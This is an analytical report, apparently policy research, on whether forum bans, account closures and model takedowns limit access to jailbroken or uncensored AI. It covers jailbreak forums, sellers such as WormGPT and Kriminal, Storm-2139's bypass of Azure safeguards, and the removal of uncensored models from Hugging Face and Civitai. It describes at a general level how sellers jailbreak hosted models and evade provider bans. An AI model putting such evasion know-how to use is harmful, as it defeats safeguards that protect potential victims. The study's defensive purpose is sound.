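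The evidence on where members went is thin. Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it was too early to know how many would stay. Two days later, somebody registered a web address for an independent forum of the same name. URLert, a website-rating service, lists that forum as having little traffic. The replacement on Voat was also small after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate. With jailbreaks, though, most of the movement could be into chat channels, which traffic estimates would not capture.

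Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the ban's effect on posts, members or how easily people can find a working jailbreak. Users also lost the forum's archive in the ban, but patches had probably already made most of its old prompts useless.

### A study that would measure the effect

Researchers could still reconstruct part of what happened. They could get the forum's activity before December 2025 from independent archives of Reddit posts, like those Shen and colleagues used. They could then count posts about jailbreaks on the rest of Reddit, public Discord servers, Telegram and X, and match usernames where possible. Reddit forums about other uses of AI could serve as the control. Reddit's clarified rule prohibits unauthorised copying, so the researchers would probably need Reddit's permission to collect new data.

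X's new terms of service, which forbid jailbreaking, took effect on January 15, 2026, four weeks after the ban, and the Christmas holidays fell in between. A drop in posts during those weeks could be due to the ban, the new terms, or the holidays.

Counting posts would not show whether jailbreaks became harder to get, however. For that, researchers would have to collect new prompts every week and test each one on two groups of models. One group would be copies of open-weight models that never change, so that any difference in the results came from the prompts. The other would be the hosted chatbots that people use. Retesting each prompt every day or two until it failed would show how long it lasted. Gasmi and colleagues designed their software to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but these intervals are too long for prompts that last only days, and they had not yet run the retests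 when they published.

It is too late to do this for the 2025 ban because the hosted models have changed since then. Testing would need to start before the next large forum closes. The researchers could also recruit people with no experience of jailbreaking, give each an hour to find a working prompt, and compare the success rate before and after the closure. That would come closest to measuring how a closure affects newcomers.

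Such a study would take months unless the effect was large. If people post ten new working prompts a week, four weeks of counts on each side of a closure are enough to detect a fall by half (from 40 to 20, with a standard error of about 8 on the difference). Detecting a fall by a fifth would take more than four months on each side, and longer still with a control group, which would add its own random variation.

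### How far would the supply have to fall?

The number of prompts that work at a given moment depends on how often new ones arrive and how long each one lasts. The following figures are invented. Suppose people post ten new working prompts a week for a popular chatbot, and each lasts a week and a half before the provider patches it. On average,

**working prompts = new prompts per week × lifespan in weeks = 10 × 1.5 = 15**

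If closing forums halves the supply, 7.5 working prompts remain on average, and a user needs only one. When prompts arrive at random and independently, the number working at a given moment follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that none works is e^−m, where m is the average number working.

| | New prompts per week | Lifespan | Average number working | Chance that none works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
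| Before any action | 10 | 1.5 weeks | 15 | 0.00003% |
| Supply halved | 5 | 1.5 weeks | 7.5 | 0.06% |
| Supply cut by 90% | 1 | 1.5 weeks | 1.5 | 22% |
| Lifespan cut by 90% | 10 | about 1 day | 1.5 | 22% |
| Both cut by two thirds | 3.3 | half a week | 1.7 | 19% |

In this example, the supply has to fall by about 90 percent before users often find nothing, and few single closures could do that. Closing FlowGPT in late 2023 might have come closest. Websites then supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, and FlowGPT was the only one of the three websites with any new prompts. But users could have posted elsewhere. Discord's 43 percent share in 2025 was spread over separate servers. Shortening the lifespan of prompts reduces the number that work as much as an equal percentage cut in supply does. The two effects multiply, so takedowns are more effective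 when providers patch faster.

Even a 90 percent cut in new jailbreak prompts mostly causes delay. If one new prompt appears each week, a person who can't find a working one waits a week on average for the next. If ten appear each week and each works for a day, the average wait is only about 17 hours, but the prompt stops working within a day, which interrupts any longer project.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that prompts fail independently, but one patch can disable many at once. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, and 39 of them now worked less than a tenth of the time. Suppose the 15 working prompts in the example belong to families of five that arrive and fail together. There are then only three independent families on average, and the chance that none works is already 5 percent. Halving the supply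 raises that chance to 22 percent, so a much smaller cut would matter than if the prompts were independent.

Takedowns would likewise do more where working prompts are already scarce, which may now be true of the best-defended chatbots. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time experts needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though they eventually succeeded against every model tested.

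The table also counts every working prompt, but a real person sees only some of them. A newcomer who knows of one forum and sees, on average, a tenth of the 15 prompts (1.5) has the same 22 percent chance of finding none. If that forum closes, the newcomer may find nothing, while an experienced member with invitations to several Discord servers loses little access. This is probably the best argument for closing a large public forum like r/ChatGPTJailbreak, but it concerns casual users, who are not the people most likely to do serious harm.

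A closure could also make prompts last longer, because providers can read public posts too. Those posts may matter because outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, as AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out. If a ban cuts new prompts from ten a week to five but drives those five into private channels, where they last three weeks instead of one and a half, the average number working at any time is still 15. Fewer people would have access to them, but those who did would have as many working prompts as before.

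Finally, software can now generate jailbreaks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarises research in which one model writes them for another without human input. People who have such software therefore rely less on forums and could still produce their own jailbreaks however many forums closed.

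## Can sellers of jailbroken AI access be put out of business?

A jailbreak seller needs a shopfront, a way to take payment and a model. The shopfront may be a website or a Telegram chatbot, which the seller advertises on hacking forums and in chat channels. Almost no sellers have built their own model. ReliaQuest, a security company that reviewed discussions on criminal forums, found that most people there try to misuse existing models because doing so is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own tools.

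Some sellers resell a hosted model. Their software adds a jailbreak to each customer's request, forwards it to the provider and returns the answer under the seller's brand. This requires an API key, a code that lets software use a model and identifies the account to bill. Sellers can open an account, buy a key or use a stolen one. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that thieves who hijack companies' AI access also resell it, and that victims have faced bills of over $100,000 in a day. Other sellers run an uncensored model on a rented server, so they need no account with an AI company.

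| Action | Seller of a jailbroken hosted model loses | Seller of an uncensored model loses |
|---|---|---|
| A forum bans the advertisement | New customers from that forum, and any reviews there | The same |
| Police or a court seize the domain | The web address, until the seller registers another | The same |
| A payment company closes the account | An easy checkout, though customers can still send cryptocurrency directly | The same |
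| A hosting company withdraws | The website | The website and perhaps the computer that runs the model |
| The AI provider closes the account | The model, until the seller gets another key | Nothing |

Most of these actions cost a seller new customers more than existing ones, who can follow the seller's Telegram channel.

### Fourteen services in 2023

The fullest study of this market, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), is now dated, as it covers listings only up to October 2023. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. Only 25 advertised malicious AI services, and these represented 14 paid products from 11 sellers. The researchers also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can publish a chatbot with custom instructions. Most of the 212 services they counted were therefore free and had no seller.

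The researchers traced the services to just eight models. Grouping those models by developer shows who could have cut them off.

| Developer that could cut off the model | Paid services | Free chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 16 |
| None (open-weight model) | 1 | 2 |
| Model not identified | 7 | 0 |

OpenAI's models powered nine in ten of the services whose model the researchers could identify, so one company can act against many sellers at once without finding out who they are or where they live. Poe and FlowGPT hosted all 198 free chatbots and could have deleted them. Lin and colleagues reported the chatbots to both sites in autumn 2023, but in March 2024, 70 percent of those on Poe and 86 percent of those on FlowGPT were still available.

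In January 2024, while clearing out old products, OpenAI retired two models that had little training to refuse requests. This unintentionally shut down three of the paid services, which depended on those models. Their sellers could have switched to another OpenAI model and added a jailbreak, but two months later they had not. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that some sellers put so little into the business that they will quit over a small obstacle.

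The researchers had obtained nine of the 14 services, and only four of the nine still worked in March 2024. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so the market would have looked almost untouched to anyone who judged it by forum listings. Counting listings could also make a takedown look more effective than it was, because most of the old advertisements a forum deletes may be for services that no longer work.

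Prices ranged from less than a dollar for 50 messages to $199 a month, and the more expensive services were not reliably better. The researchers gave the nine services 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites, three times each. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, produced code that compiled (a computer could turn it into a program) in 57 percent of its responses to code requests. For XXXGPT, which cost $90 a month, the figure was 5 percent.

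When the researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two known weaknesses in one piece of software, they received 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. In a test, 83 volunteers recognised 78 percent of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of those written by humans. The models behind these services are obsolete, so today's sellers can offer far better output.

The finding about fraud may have held up better. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access to any of them. TrendAI, the research arm of a security company, also thought at the time that most of WormGPT's rivals looked like scams or half-finished products.

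### WormGPT and the people who took its name

WormGPT went on sale on Hack Forums in June 2023 as a chatbot without ChatGPT's restrictions and became the best-known product of its kind. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, so no AI company could have cut off its access to the model.

WormGPT shut down on August 8, 2023, after Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about computer crime, named its developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, that same day. The site had traced him through his old pseudonyms, using a Hack Forums feature that links a user's accounts. According to Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, WormGPT's operators blamed media exposure for the shutdown.

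Exposure might have less effect on other sellers. The programmer talked to the reporter willingly, had already blocked subjects such as ransomware and murder, and said he wanted to return to legitimate work. He may have been looking for a way to quit. A seller who lives where the police have no interest in him has less to fear from being named in the press.

WormGPT was also a small business. Its developer claimed about 200 customers. Lin and colleagues found 84 payments to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between July 20 and September 12, totaling $28,325. Other customers may have paid earlier or by other means. The last payment came five weeks after WormGPT shut down, and the sales site was still online in June 2024.

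Other sellers soon used the WormGPT name. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* reported that WormGPT and DarkBERT, another discontinued product, were for sale again the next year. In October 2024 someone advertised a new WormGPT on BreachForums, and in February 2025 someone else advertised another. Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, got access to both and got them to reveal their instructions. The 2024 version appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the 2025 version on Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Chatbots can be wrong about what they are, so this is decent evidence but not proof. WormGPT 4 appeared later still and costs as little as $220 for lifetime access, according to CyberScoop.

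Rapid7, another security company, now describes "WormGPT" as a generic name for unrestricted AI. Nobody controls the name, so buyers can't tell from it who is selling, whereas sellers on the drug markets could use an encryption key to prove they were the same person as before. The 2023 closure therefore ended one business, but the demand remained, and new sellers could benefit from the publicity.

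### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected Azure customers' login details exposed on public websites, used them to reach the models, and altered the service to get around its safeguards. It then resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into people who wrote the tools, people who supplied them to customers, and the customers.

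In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation, and the case became public in January. Members of the operation began guessing in their chat channels who the defendants were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members, and one alleged in an email that a rival's service had more than 3,500 users. In late February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, whom Claims Journal (2025) places in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

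The members' reaction looks like the distrust that police tried to create among booter customers. It was also useful because frightened members supplied evidence. A company can also bring a civil lawsuit without waiting for the police.

Microsoft concludes that the action disrupted the group and created a "powerful deterrent". Its evidence for deterrence is a handful of chat messages and emails that it selected. It gives no figures for how much stolen access the group sold before and after the seizure, or for how many customers went elsewhere. Hack Forums members also became more nervous after the British fake booters, but attack counts showed no clear effect. Thieves other than Storm-2139 were still reselling companies' AI access in November 2026, nearly two years after the lawsuit.

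### Three sellers in 2026

Nearly everything known about current sellers comes from security companies, which earn more when customers are worried. ThreatDown, for example, announced its 2026 research by warning that organisations had about six months to prepare for the next generation of AI-powered attacks, and Simonovich's article on WormGPT ends with a list of Cato products to use. These companies' technical findings can still be sound, but their reports often repeat a seller's advertising alongside things the researchers checked.

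| | What the seller advertises | What researchers established | Who could cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriminal | An unrestricted AI that is not a jailbreak of another company's model | Its own code lists Grok as the main model | xAI |
| Luciferus | Its own model with 120 billion parameters | It returned malware code in one test, and nobody ran the code | Probably nobody |
| The service Cato describes | A full check of a website's weaknesses in under ten minutes | The seller's forum posts | Anthropic, for part of it |

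Kriminal operates on the open web, is listed on Google, and charges from $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found the names of its suppliers in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Kriminal used Grok for all ordinary chat and open-weight Mistral and Llama models, accessed through the intermediary OpenRouter, for specialised jobs. It also offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, though the code did not show how Kriminal got access to it. Google and Cloudflare supplied the hosting and network services, and NowPayments handled the cryptocurrency payments.

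SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) says ThreatDown is the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes. ThreatDown's evidence about the suppliers is strong, because Kriminal's operators had no reason to fake a list of billing pages that was for their own use. ThreatDown also got the chatbot to name Grok as its model, but rightly treats this as weaker evidence.

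The report calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in its market. Kriminal claims on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages, about eight per user. Ten customers on the most expensive plan could send nearly that many messages in one month. If these figures are right, most users tried Kriminal only briefly, and the business is much smaller than the publicity suggests. ThreatDown's article does not report any test of whether Kriminal's help with crime is any good.

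xAI could close Kriminal's account without help from Kriminal's other suppliers. It receives the customers' requests, and Kriminal attaches the same block of jailbreak instructions to each one, so xAI could search for that text. ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to close because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. That is true of Cloudflare, which sees traffic but not its purpose, and of NowPayments, which sees a payment but not the purchase, but it is not true of xAI.

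On August 24, 2026, a seller advertised **Luciferus**, an uncensored AI, on the hacking forum Exploit. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes what the security company Sophos learned after finding the advertisement. The seller says Luciferus is more reliable than jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude because no provider can patch it. The advertisement lists plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the seller's website gives them different names and prices between $22 and about $47. Sophos could not confirm that the seller had built a model, and thought with low confidence that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

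Sophos used Luciferus's cheapest plan to request a simple program for controlling someone else's computer remotely. Luciferus supplied source code and an explanation in Russian. This shows that it answers such requests, but not that the program works. Lin and colleagues' exploit test showed that the gap between supplying code and supplying code that works can be large, although models have improved greatly since.

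Other sellers use open-weight models. Nytheon AI, which advertised on Telegram and the Russian-language forum XSS, combined several of them, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found uncensored models built into hundreds of malicious applications. It is unclear which models some other services use, such as MessiahGPT, a service on BreachForums whose claims researchers could not verify (Ticong, 2026, *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*).

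The service that Cato Networks describes began with a free guide to jailbreaking Claude, which a new member of a Russian-language crime forum posted in March 2026. He said he wanted to earn trust before selling anything. In June he returned with a tool that scans websites for weaknesses, using Claude for some of the work and an open-weight model for the rest. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, sees this as a blueprint for other criminals.

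That may be so, but in June the seller was still offering free access to his first fifty testers and looking for partners to help him make money. Maor reports no sales and no independent test of the tool. He also considers the seller's claim to have used leaked instructions from Fable 5, a more advanced Anthropic model, very important, because he thinks such instructions are the main thing stopping the model from helping criminals. But refusals come mostly from training, so the leak is probably less serious than he suggests.

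### How much does an account ban hurt?

AI providers ban misusers. Anthropic (2025) describes closing the accounts behind a scam and passing its findings to the authorities. How well bans work against sellers depends on how quickly they can get new accounts, and the low prices are discouraging. Maor reports that the seller in his article pointed forum members to a reseller who offered Claude keys for $4.

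WormGPT's known revenue in 2023 came to about $525 a day. For a business of that size, the cost of replacement keys would equal revenue only if the provider closed a $4 key every 11 minutes:

**$4 ÷ $525 per day = 0.0076 days ≈ 11 minutes**

This comparison mixes a 2026 price with 2023 revenue, and a cheap key may stop working after a few hours because its real owner notices the bill. But the gap between price and revenue is so large that the price of keys alone is unlikely to put a seller out of business. Bans hurt sellers mainly by interrupting the service. If an account lasts a day and the seller needs two hours to replace it, customers still have access 92 percent of the time. If it lasts two hours, they have access only half the time, and many would presumably ask for their money back. A seller can avoid these interruptions by keeping spare keys.

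Providers therefore do better to recognise a seller's requests than to pursue accounts one at a time. Kriminal's fixed block of instructions would make this easy at first, but sellers can rewrite such text. The Grok-based WormGPT had different instructions when Simonovich checked again a few days later.

Sellers can also switch to an open-weight model. Kriminal already had Mistral and Llama connected, and the seller in Maor's article recommended several alternatives for requests that Claude refused, including a rented server for about $3 an hour. A seller who switches after a ban loses the difference in quality between the hosted model and the best open-weight one. This difference is shrinking, at least for hacking, where Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the leading companies' models. Account bans will therefore probably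 do less damage to sellers each year, even if providers get better at them.

They should still stop some people. The three sellers who gave up when OpenAI retired its old models could have switched but didn't. Anthropic also describes a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write working malware without Claude. Someone like that might find another model, but would have to learn to use it, and it might not be good enough.

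### Which booter findings carry over?

Seizing domains will probably work even less well than it did against booters, many of which soon returned. A booter operator has to maintain attack servers or buy capacity from someone who does. Someone reselling a hosted model needs only an API key, some jailbreak text and a simple website, so replacements will probably appear sooner.

Payment companies also have less influence than PayPal had over booters, because jailbreak sellers have mostly asked for cryptocurrency from the start. NowPayments could drop Kriminal, which would then have to take payments directly, as WormGPT did. That would put off customers who find cryptocurrency confusing, though they have already managed to pay with it once.

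Closing the places where sellers advertise looks more promising. The longest dip in booter attacks came after Hack Forums closed its booter section, and new jailbreak sellers depend on forums in much the same way. The seller in Maor's article had no reputation in March and used a forum to build one. If moderators had deleted his guide and banned him, he would have had fewer people to sell to in June. But a forum whose members are mostly criminals has little reason to do this. Kriminal can also reach customers through Google, so a forum ban would do little to it unless search engines removed it too.

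Undermining customers' trust might hurt sellers most. Customers already have good reason to worry about paying and getting nothing, and they cannot tell one WormGPT from another. Police could easily set up fake shops, as they did with booters, because real ones are so simple. Customers may also type their plans into the chatbot, so they would have more to fear from a police-run shop than someone who only looked at a fake booter.

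However, jailbreak customers who stop trusting sellers can copy a free prompt or download an uncensored model, whereas booter customers would need skill to generate a large attack another way. Lin and colleagues found that free public jailbreaks could produce material very similar to that of the paid services, and WormGPT's own developer told Krebs on Security that his product had "no difference from any other uncensored AI". Distrust could therefore ruin many sellers while changing little for customers willing to spend an evening learning. It would do more to stop people who pay because they cannot or will not learn to do this themselves.

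Nobody has measured which group is larger, but providers could at least measure the effect of their own account bans. If xAI closed Kriminal's account, it could search its logs for the same instructions arriving from new accounts. That would show how soon the seller came back and how many requests the new accounts sent, until he rewrote the instructions or moved to a model that xAI does not run.

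## Can an uncensored model be withdrawn once it has been published?

When a seller runs an uncensored model, no AI company can cut off access by closing an account, so the remaining option is to remove the model itself. A site that hosts the file can delete it in minutes. Whether this withdraws the model depends on how many other copies exist, who holds them, and how easily someone could make a new one.

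### How an uncensored model reaches its users

An uncensored model usually passes through several hands before anyone uses it.

| Stage | What happens | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A company publishes an open-weight model that refuses harmful requests | The company, but only from its own page |
| Altered model | Someone strips out most of the refusals and publishes the result | The hosting site |
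| Compressed copy | A redistributor converts the altered model into a smaller file | The hosting site |
| Registry | A catalogue lets people install the model with one command | The registry's operator |
| Application | A developer builds a chatbot or other tool around the model | The site that hosts the code |

Redistributors are useful because most people can't run a full-size model, and redistributors offer compressed copies. Compression stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Compression does not bring the refusals back. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that compressed copies answered 68 percent of harmful requests in tests, compared with 72 percent for the models they came from.

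10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this supply chain. The company, which researches AI threats, searched Hugging Face, the largest site for publishing AI models, for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each altered model.

At least 1,055 accounts had published an altered model, and 61 percent of these had published only one. Compression was more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of the three describes itself as part of another's team, so there may be only two operators. The largest account takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with them.

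Altering a model required some knowledge of how its internals work until November 2025, when an automated tool appeared that reduced the job to a single command. Output rose from about 89 altered models a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It produced 54 percent of new altered models in early 2026, so people made roughly 155 a month in other ways, which is still well above the old average. Output may already have been growing before the tool appeared, which a 22-month average would hide.

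10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also anything that specifically exploits the lack of refusals. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, two security professionals reviewed 229 such applications and judged only 14 of them, or 6 percent, malicious. All 14 were for "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, a category that includes sexual and self-harm themes as well as an application that imitates Hitler. Most of the 1,643 applications seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, or an average of seven each.

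The main weakness of 10a Labs' figures is that an AI model, GPT-5, sorted the search results in a single pass and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement. It rejected 30 percent of the results as irrelevant, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. Some of the 3,471 altered models may not be uncensored, and the search may have missed others. The figures also count Hugging Face pages, so the same model can appear more than once.

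### Why the counts differ

Two earlier studies counted uncensored models on Hugging Face and got different totals, mainly because they counted different things. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for terms such as "uncensored" and "role-play" and kept the 8,608 results that generate text. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* started with models known to be uncensored and used software to trace other models built from them or from the same training data.

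| | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| What counts | Any model without proper safeguards | Any text model that matches the search terms | Altered models, their copies and blends, and 178 harmful datasets |
| Compressed copies | 75% | Over half | 66% |

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts models that never had safeguards as uncensored. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on its list are standard developer releases that nobody altered to stop them refusing requests. These seven account for about 73 million of roughly 179 million downloads. To remove them, a host would have to withdraw ordinary open-weight models, which is a much bigger step than deleting altered ones.

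Sokhansanj's search is too broad in a different way. It can include role-play models that are meant for harmless fiction and still refuse other requests. One of the 25 accounts with the most downloads may be listed only because its name contains "freedom", which matches the search term "freed".

*Consiglieres* reports that a sample of 84 uncensored models answered 69 percent of harmful requests on average. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models, which complied with 74 percent, compared with 19 percent for five unaltered models. Most altered models therefore still refuse some of the time, so counts of altered models are a poor guide to how many would satisfy a determined misuser.

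The studies agree that most of the files are compressed copies and that a few accounts matter far more than the rest. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts had 61 percent of the 43 million recorded downloads and 20 accounts had 86 percent. (The paper's abstract attributes the first figure to the top 5 percent of accounts, but the results make clear that it is the top five.)

Sokhansanj also concludes that compressed copies receive only 10 percent of downloads, which would make redistributors much less important than their output suggests. This can't be right, because the largest redistributor in 10a Labs' data accounts for 21.5 percent of downloads in Sokhansanj's data by itself. The 10 percent figure probably comes from treating a model as uncompressed whenever its page does not mention compression.

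### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose that hosting sites try to remove one uncensored model completely. On average it exists as one altered model and 2.4 compressed copies, or 3.4 files. If the sites remove each file with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

**1 − 0.9^3.4 ≈ 0.30**

To bring that chance down to 5 percent, they would have to remove each file with a probability of 98.5 percent.

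Real files do not disappear independently, and few models have exactly the average number of copies. The next table shows what happens when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that at least one file survives |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, independent removals | 1 − 0.9^3.4 | 30% |
| All the compressed copies are in one account, which the host removes or keeps as a whole | 1 − 0.9^2 | 19% |
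| The model has 9.4 compressed copies | 1 − 0.9^10.4 | 67% |
| The model has 73 compressed copies | 1 − 0.9^74 | 99.96% |
| Average model with an extra copy on a site that removes only 20% of such files | 1 − 0.9^3.4 × 0.2 | 86% |

Copies from the same account are easier to remove, because the host can delete many of them with one decision. Half of all the copies came from three accounts.

The models that people want most are harder to withdraw because they are copied more. The 9.4 in the table is the average number of compressed copies per model for one popular producer, whose 192 altered models had about 1,800 copies in total. Other producers' models averaged 1.9. The 73 is the number of compressed copies that volunteers made of an uncensored model commissioned by a company that sells access to AI models. Hosts could easily remove an obscure model with no copies, but few people would notice.

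Copies on other sites are common. *Consiglieres* searched five other hosting sites for its 11,598 models and found 3,826 (33 percent) on at least one. Smaller sites often import models from Hugging Face to attract users, so a file can spread without any effort by its uploader. Deletion at Hugging Face would therefore do more if the importing sites also deleted their copies. Two of the five sites, including the one with the most uncensored models, promised improvements after receiving the findings.

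No host can delete a copy on somebody's own computer, and the owner may upload it again. Suppose 1,000 people have saved a model, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of re-uploading it if it is deleted. The chance that nobody does is 0.998^1000, or about 14 percent. If only 50 people have saved it, the chance is about 90 percent. Sokhansanj's figures imply an average of about 5,000 downloads per model, but the same person or server may download a file many times. The typical model must also have far fewer downloads than this average, because a few accounts get most of them.

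Even if every copy of an uncensored model disappeared, someone could remake it as long as the original model remained online. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 with 2024 technology. A host could prevent this only by also withdrawing the originals, which are mainstream products of American, European and Chinese companies. Developers can also try to train safeguards that are harder to remove. Deleting uncensored text models can therefore make them harder to get, but not impossible.

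### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, carried out the largest removal that anyone has followed up when it banned models that imitate real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Most of the banned files were adapters, small add-ons that teach an image model what a particular person looks like. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) had counted 33,804 such adapters in January, about 15 percent of the site's total.

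After the ban, the same two researchers compiled a list of at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted. (The number may be higher than the earlier count because of new uploads in the spring, or because it includes models that Civitai had not previously labelled as real people.) They gave the list to a reporter, who by July had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

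Civitai announced the ban in advance and gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their models. Users were already organising an archive on Discord, because Civitai had warned earlier in May that its content rules would have to change. The archive channel grew to hundreds of members, and some shared software for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. A host that deletes models without notice would at least limit the archive to what people had already saved.

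The archivists gave the files meaningless names, such as "Test model", so that neither moderators nor anyone searching for a celebrity would find them. They also built a website as an index. A visitor could enter a deleted model's name, old address or hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents), and the index showed sample images and a link to the copy on Hugging Face.

The 5,000 files are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, but more than a tenth certainly survived. The reporter searched the archivists' own index, so the count misses any copies they had not listed, and they were still adding more. It also leaves out other hosting sites, private channels and users' own computers, which Wagner and Cetinic point out no ban can reach. The archivists presumably started with the models they valued most. If so, these 5,000 files may have accounted for much more than a tenth of all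 use.

Even so, many people probably lost easy access. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, and they could search for a name and see examples at once. After the ban, a newcomer needed to know that the index existed. Someone who had heard of Civitai from a friend might give up, whereas a member of the archive channel lost almost nothing. Casual and committed users split in the same way after the drug-market closures and the Reddit bans.

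No one has measured the loss directly. There are no published download figures for the re-uploaded files. After MrDeepfakes closed that same month, deepfake activity did not collapse on the sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. Some people will also have found substitutes. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises a test by AI Forensics, a research group, in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face made fake nude images without any attempt to get around safeguards. An editing tool works from a photograph, so its user does not need an adapter for the person pictured.

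The adapters in the Civitai case were small enough that hundreds of volunteers could move thousands of them within weeks. The most common file size for the uncensored text models in Sokhansanj's data is about 16 gigabytes. Archivists would need far more storage and time to save 5,000 of those, so a sudden deletion of text models might leave a smaller share online than in the Civitai case.

### How Hugging Face has responded

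Hugging Face was slow to remove the re-uploaded models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests. Yet a group of Hugging Face executives had called for an end to deepfake pornography the year before, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

The company could have found exact copies quickly, because the researchers' list included each file's hash. Hashes are less useful against uncensored text models, because any change to a file produces a different hash and redistributors change every file they compress. To identify altered copies, a host would have to check where a model came from and test how it behaves, which takes more work than comparing hashes.

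It is unclear whether Hugging Face's rules allow uncensored text models. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests will help with all of these, but its maker may not have designed it for any of them. The company also depends on users to report violations, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. About a sixth of the models in that study carried a "not for all audiences" label, which warns visitors but leaves the file available.

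In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an advanced open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that a month later the same developer still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other developers were still offering models for cyberattacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it by producing working ransomware. In July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags that mean "uncensored". Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that model.

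This removal can hardly have reduced what anyone could do, since the same person offered a close equivalent. It might discourage developers from advertising models for crime, which would make such models a little harder for beginners to recognise. But a rule based on how developers describe a model also gives them a reason to describe it more innocently, as the archivists did with their "test models".

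Newer models could do more harm than WormGPT, which ran on a small model from 2021. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after they removed its restrictions.

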